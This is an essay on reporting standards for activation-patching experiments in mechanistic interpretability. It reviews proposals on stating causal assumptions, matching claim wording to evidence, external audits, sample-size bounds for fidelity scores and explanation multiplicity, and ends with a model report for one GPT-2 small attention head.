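Many disagreements about patching appeared only when someone re-ran an experiment with a different counterfactual input, replacement value or metric. A paper that states these choices and tries an alternative saves its readers part of that work. Several papers from 2026 propose reporting standards that would catch rather different mistakes.

### Stating the assumptions

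In econometrics, a paper that claims one thing causes another has to say what must be true for its data to support the claim. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want the same for interpretability. They call these conditions identification assumptions, and their norm has five parts. A paper should:

1. say in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim or only reports an association;
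2. name the strategy that supports the causal claim;
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each;
4. for each core assumption, test it, show how the results change if it fails, or say what finding would count against it;
5. discuss how the conclusions change if the assumptions fail.

Activation patching assumes that the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, that patching doesn't switch on dormant parallel circuits, and that the metric captures the behaviour in question.

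Wang and colleagues would have found the second assumption awkward to state for their IOI circuit because the circuit has backup heads. The norm of stating assumptions is useful because it exposes such problems. It would also have prompted a check for the kind of hidden pathways that Makelov and colleagues later found.

But none of the three assumptions covers the counterfactual input. A paper could fully follow the norm without reporting whether its replacement values came from a name swap or from prompts with three new names, although that choice changes which heads look important.

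To show that the norm is needed, Lin and Liu audited ten papers, with one person doing the coding. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some in passing. Eight relied at least partly on a validation metric, such as faithfulness, without separately stating what would make that metric evidence for a causal claim. Lin and Liu picked the papers to cover several methods, so they don't offer these counts as estimates for the field.

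In a second audit, two people coded 30 papers and again found no section on assumptions. This adds very little evidence, because the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method. An abstract wouldn't normally reveal whether the paper has such a section.

The coders also disagreed a lot about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (Cohen's kappa was 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A later re-coding matched the settled codes barely better than chance (kappa 0.08). Either 19 or 26 papers used a validation metric in place of assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements. They take the low agreement as a sign that papers don't state their assumptions clearly, which may be right, but a vague coding scheme would also produce low agreement.

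### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, look at the wording of claims instead. They use Judea Pearl's ladder of causal evidence, which has three rungs: association (what goes together), intervention (what happens if someone changes something), and counterfactual (what would have happened in one particular case). "Counterfactual" has a different meaning here than in "counterfactual input". A patching experiment that uses a counterfactual input is still on the intervention rung.

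If patching a layer changes how often a model refuses, a paper can report that intervening on the layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. That result doesn't justify claiming that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks.

Applying this standard would reveal when a paper goes from "restoring these heads restores the behaviour" to "these heads are the circuit", a step that seems to be common. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that 47% to 54% of the claims used wording that a reader could take as stronger than the evidence. The uncertainty is larger than that range suggests, because language models annotated the claims, and the share ranged from 34% to 66% when seven models applied the same codebook.

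The scheme also uses its terms inconsistently. The codebook puts "encodes" on the top rung, but the checklist for authors puts "X encodes Y" on the bottom one. The checklist also counts activation patching as interventional evidence and interchange interventions as counterfactual evidence. Heimersheim and Nanda treat "activation patching" and "interchange interventions" as two names for one technique, so a researcher could move up a rung by using the second name.

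The last three of the checklist's seven entries don't depend on the ladder and are probably the most useful. They cover which alternative explanations remain, what the researcher varied to test robustness (prompt templates, random seeds, or the choice between zero, mean, and resampling ablation), and where the claim stops applying.

### Auditing somebody else's result

The two standards above cover what authors should disclose. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, want outsiders to be able to check authors' work. They cite two studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their methods differed too much for the results to be compared. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, failed results and criticisms,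 and over time develop them into shared guidelines.

Their draft guideline for patching has ten steps. An auditor checks, among other things, that the corrupted prompts look like natural inputs and change the behaviour, that the metric fits the hypothesis, and that part of the result can be reproduced. The auditor then repeats the analysis with other metrics, corruptions, seeds and prompt distributions.

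In an invented example of this procedure, a study claims to have found the components that let a model recognise a possible heart attack from a short description of a patient. Its corrupted prompts replace the key symptoms with realistic alternatives. The auditors reproduce the main plots but notice that the study measured success only by the probability of the label "urgent". When they use the logit difference between "urgent" and "non-urgent" instead, several of the supposedly important components have no effect or a negative one, so the auditors reject the claim.

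The audit catches the problem with the metric but probably misses one with the counterfactual. The auditors approve the corrupted prompts because the text stays fluent and the model's answers get worse. They never try a second kind of corruption, although they are supposed to under the ten-step guideline. If the original prompts mention chest pressure and the corrupted ones don't, a component that merely responds to words about the chest would pass the audit.

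### Saying what the score is an average over

A patching score is an average over some set of prompts and interventions, and papers don't always say which. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, makes this explicit by defining every score as

θ = E[ Y(X, I) ]

X is an input from a declared distribution, I is an intervention from another declared distribution, and Y is a score between 0 and 1. For patching, X is a pair of original and counterfactual prompts, I is the set of components to restore, and Y is the usual recovery score. Changing how the counterfactual prompts are built changes the distribution of X, and therefore θ.

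Asiaee clips the recovery score to the range from 0 to 1. This simplifies the mathematics, but a head that pushes against the correct name then scores 0, the same as a head that does nothing. A paper that uses this method should also report the unclipped average.

With a bounded score, Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of tests needed to estimate θ to within ε, with a probability of at most δ of missing:

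n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

A margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence requires ln(40) / 0.005, or 738 prompt pairs. Halving the margin to 0.025 quadruples this to 2,952. Scanning all 144 heads of GPT-2 small creates more chances for a fluke. The simplest correction divides δ by 144, which raises the number of pairs needed for a margin of 0.05 to 1,732.

The formula assumes that the researcher fixes n in advance. Someone who checks after every hundred pairs and stops when the result looks good will be wrong more often than 5% of the time. Asiaee's remedy is to spread the permitted error over all possible stopping points, giving the nth one a share of

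δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

These shares add up to δ, so the intervals stay valid however often the researcher checks the results. The intervals are wider, though: at 738 pairs the margin grows from 0.05 to about 0.11.

Another construction recovers most of the loss. For each possible value of θ, a hypothetical gambler bets against that value as the scores come in. The construction rules the value out once the gambler's money has grown twentyfold (for δ = 0.05). It rules out wrong values quickly when the scores vary little. On IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, the margin after 2,000 samples was about 0.07 with the Hoeffding version and 0.005 with betting.

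None of this helps if the declared distribution is the wrong one, as an experiment on a network that reads handwritten digits shows. Asiaee kept the 256 of one layer's 512 units whose activations varied most and removed the rest. Each test swapped some of the remaining units' values for their values on another image, in both the full and the reduced network, and checked whether the two networks still named the same digit. They agreed 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%.

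The reduced network is the same in both cases, so "fidelity 0.99" means little without the swap probability. The milder test is also easy to pass, since a network missing a random half of the layer's units scored 0.954 on it.

Asiaee's evidence on counterfactual prompts is thinner. The paper lists different corruption baselines for patching among the things to vary in its sensitivity experiment, but it reports results only for four swap probabilities and three measures of disagreement. It therefore doesn't show how much a certified patching score changes when the corrupted prompts are varied. It also doesn't specify how the original and corrupted prompts differ in the IOI experiment, although the input distribution is the first item on its own reporting checklist.

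### How much one disclosed choice settles

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, suggests that stating the counterfactual input is not enough to determine a result. Mahale searched for IOI circuits in GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published code. The combinations differed in search method, replacement value, corrupted prompts, metric, size threshold, prompt template and random seed. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, giving the layers that matter most and the number of components in the circuit.

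Two combinations picked at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) credited the early layers, and the next (28.5%) credited the late ones. Holding the corrupted prompts constant lowered the disagreement only to 70.9%, and holding the replacement method constant lowered it to 70.1%. Holding the metric constant lowered it the most, but only to 59.4%.

These figures probably overstate the problem. The statements include the circuit's size, which depends partly on the threshold. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and asked only which layers mattered, the disagreement fell to 27.1%. More than half of the combinations produced no usable circuit, and the remaining ones are weighted towards one metric. The grid also treats every published setting as equally defensible, though researchers use some of them to answer different questions. Still,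 27% is a lot of disagreement over whether a behaviour is in the early, middle or late layers, and a reader probably couldn't interpret a circuit without knowing most of these settings.

Mahale proposes filing a statement only if it is the most common one and covers a large enough share of the defensible settings. The loosest version of this rule requires at least 80%. No version of the IOI statement passed.

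### A model report

Together, these standards cover most of what a patching paper needs to report, though none is written mainly for the counterfactual input. The table applies them to a small claim about head 5.5, an induction head in the IOI circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues published the two rankings in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. The other entries describe what a researcher would run and report.

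| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In GPT-2 small, head 5.5 helps signal that a name has already occurred |
| Original prompts | IOI prompts ("John and Mary … John"), with the templates and the list of names |
| Counterfactual prompts | The same sentences with three new names, so that none repeats ("Alice and Bob … Charlie") |
| Replacement value | The head's output on the paired counterfactual prompt |
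| Direction | Noising, with the denoising result beside it |
| Positions | All positions, then only the second mention of the repeated name, where the head should act |
| Metric | Drop in logit difference, with the logits of both names shown separately |
| Main result | Second of 144 heads |
| Spread | Number of pairs, a 95% interval for the mean drop, and the range covered by the middle half of the pairs |
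| Second contrast | Swap of the second subject ("John and Mary … Mary"), which keeps a repetition. Prediction: a small drop. Result: outside the top 26 |
| Negative control | New names that repeat in the same place ("Alice and Bob … Alice"). Prediction: a small drop |
| Scope | GPT-2 small, these templates, with the other heads intact. No claim that the head detects the repetition by itself, or that no other head does |

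The second contrast is useful because the swap should have had a large effect if the head mainly carried *which* name repeats. But a swap also roughly doubles the effect of heads that favour one name over the other, so head 5.5 could fall in the published rankings without its own drop in logits getting any smaller. The report should therefore give that drop as well as the rank.

The negative control tests whether patching in any output from a different prompt would disrupt the model. It uses new names in the same grammatical pattern, a change Heimersheim and Nanda list as a way to find where the model represents the names themselves. If this control disrupted the model as much as patching from the prompt without a repeated name, the claim about repetition would be in doubt.

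Weaker controls are more common. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) repeats its experiment with random vectors in place of real activations. This tests whether any disturbance would have the same effect, but not whether any *natural* activation would. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit outperformed all 100. This comparison is worth reporting, but it is an easy test to pass because most random connections have little to do with the task.

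If the claim is about a whole circuit, the spread should also cover repeated searches. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) found that ACDC returned substantially different circuits when only the order in which it visited the heads within a layer changed. The paper also showed that edge attribution patching is sensitive to details that shouldn't matter by changing only the names in the prompts.

### Cost, box-ticking and easy contrasts

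The extra computing is modest for a single head. Three counterfactuals in two directions with 738 pairs require 4,428 patched runs, while scanning all 144 heads once with the same pairs requires about 106,000. Repeating a whole search takes much more computing, and for large models may be unrealistic more than a few times.

Record-keeping takes almost no effort if the software does it. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitKIT*, describe a library that stores the task, the model, the search method and its settings in the same file as the circuit's scores, and runs six kinds of check instead of one. Adding a second contrast takes more human effort because it requires another set of prompt pairs. Seth and colleagues call building well-formed pairs the practical bottleneck outside a few standard tasks.

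Box-ticking is a more serious worry. An author can satisfy the fourth part of Lin and Liu's norm by writing one sentence about what finding would count against an assumption, without ever looking for that finding. Two replies to this worry both leave reviewers to catch it. Lin and Liu say reviewers should learn to tell real tests from perfunctory ones, and Lan and colleagues say that passing a checklist should be only one of several grounds for trusting a study.

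A prediction on a second contrast is harder to fake, especially if the author writes it down first. For the grid study, Mahale fixed the thresholds in advance and drafted an abstract for each possible outcome. Planning a test in advance doesn't guarantee that it is sensible, however. One planned comparison made the discovered circuits look less stable than random ones (73.2% disagreement against 67.7%), but the order reversed when Mahale compared circuits of equal size (27.5% against 42.3%).

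Reported failures are good evidence that an author isn't treating the tests as a formality. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) reports one candidate group of heads that differed from random groups by more than five standard deviations, but in the wrong direction. If the paper had given only the size of the difference, this would have looked like a success.

Authors can also choose contrasts that are bound not to contradict their claim. For example, a second set of random names is formally another counterfactual distribution, but using it would hardly ever change the result. Asiaee recommends reporting a range from weak to strong interventions, which helps when the interventions differ only in strength. With prompts, it's usually better to pick a contrast that should give a different result if a rival explanation is right, such as the name swap for head 5.5. Benchmarks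 with fixed counterfactuals remove the author's choice, but they cover only a few tasks.

The most serious objection is Lin and Liu's slogan, "Validation is not identification." A result can pass every check in the table and still have the wrong explanation. Asiaee's IOI experiment is an example, although Asiaee doesn't present it as one. Restoring three name movers recovered 96.4% of the original behaviour, and 110 samples were enough to certify a score above 90%. But this was denoising, so the restored outputs already depended on earlier heads that detect the repeated name. The certificate is correct, but it would be wrong to conclude that the three heads perform the task on their own.

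Asiaee accepts this, and says the method solves the problem of estimating a score but not the problem of determining what the score identifies. A full report wouldn't solve the second problem either, but readers would learn from it that the three heads came from a denoising run. Anyone who knows how denoising works could see from that alone why so few heads were enough.
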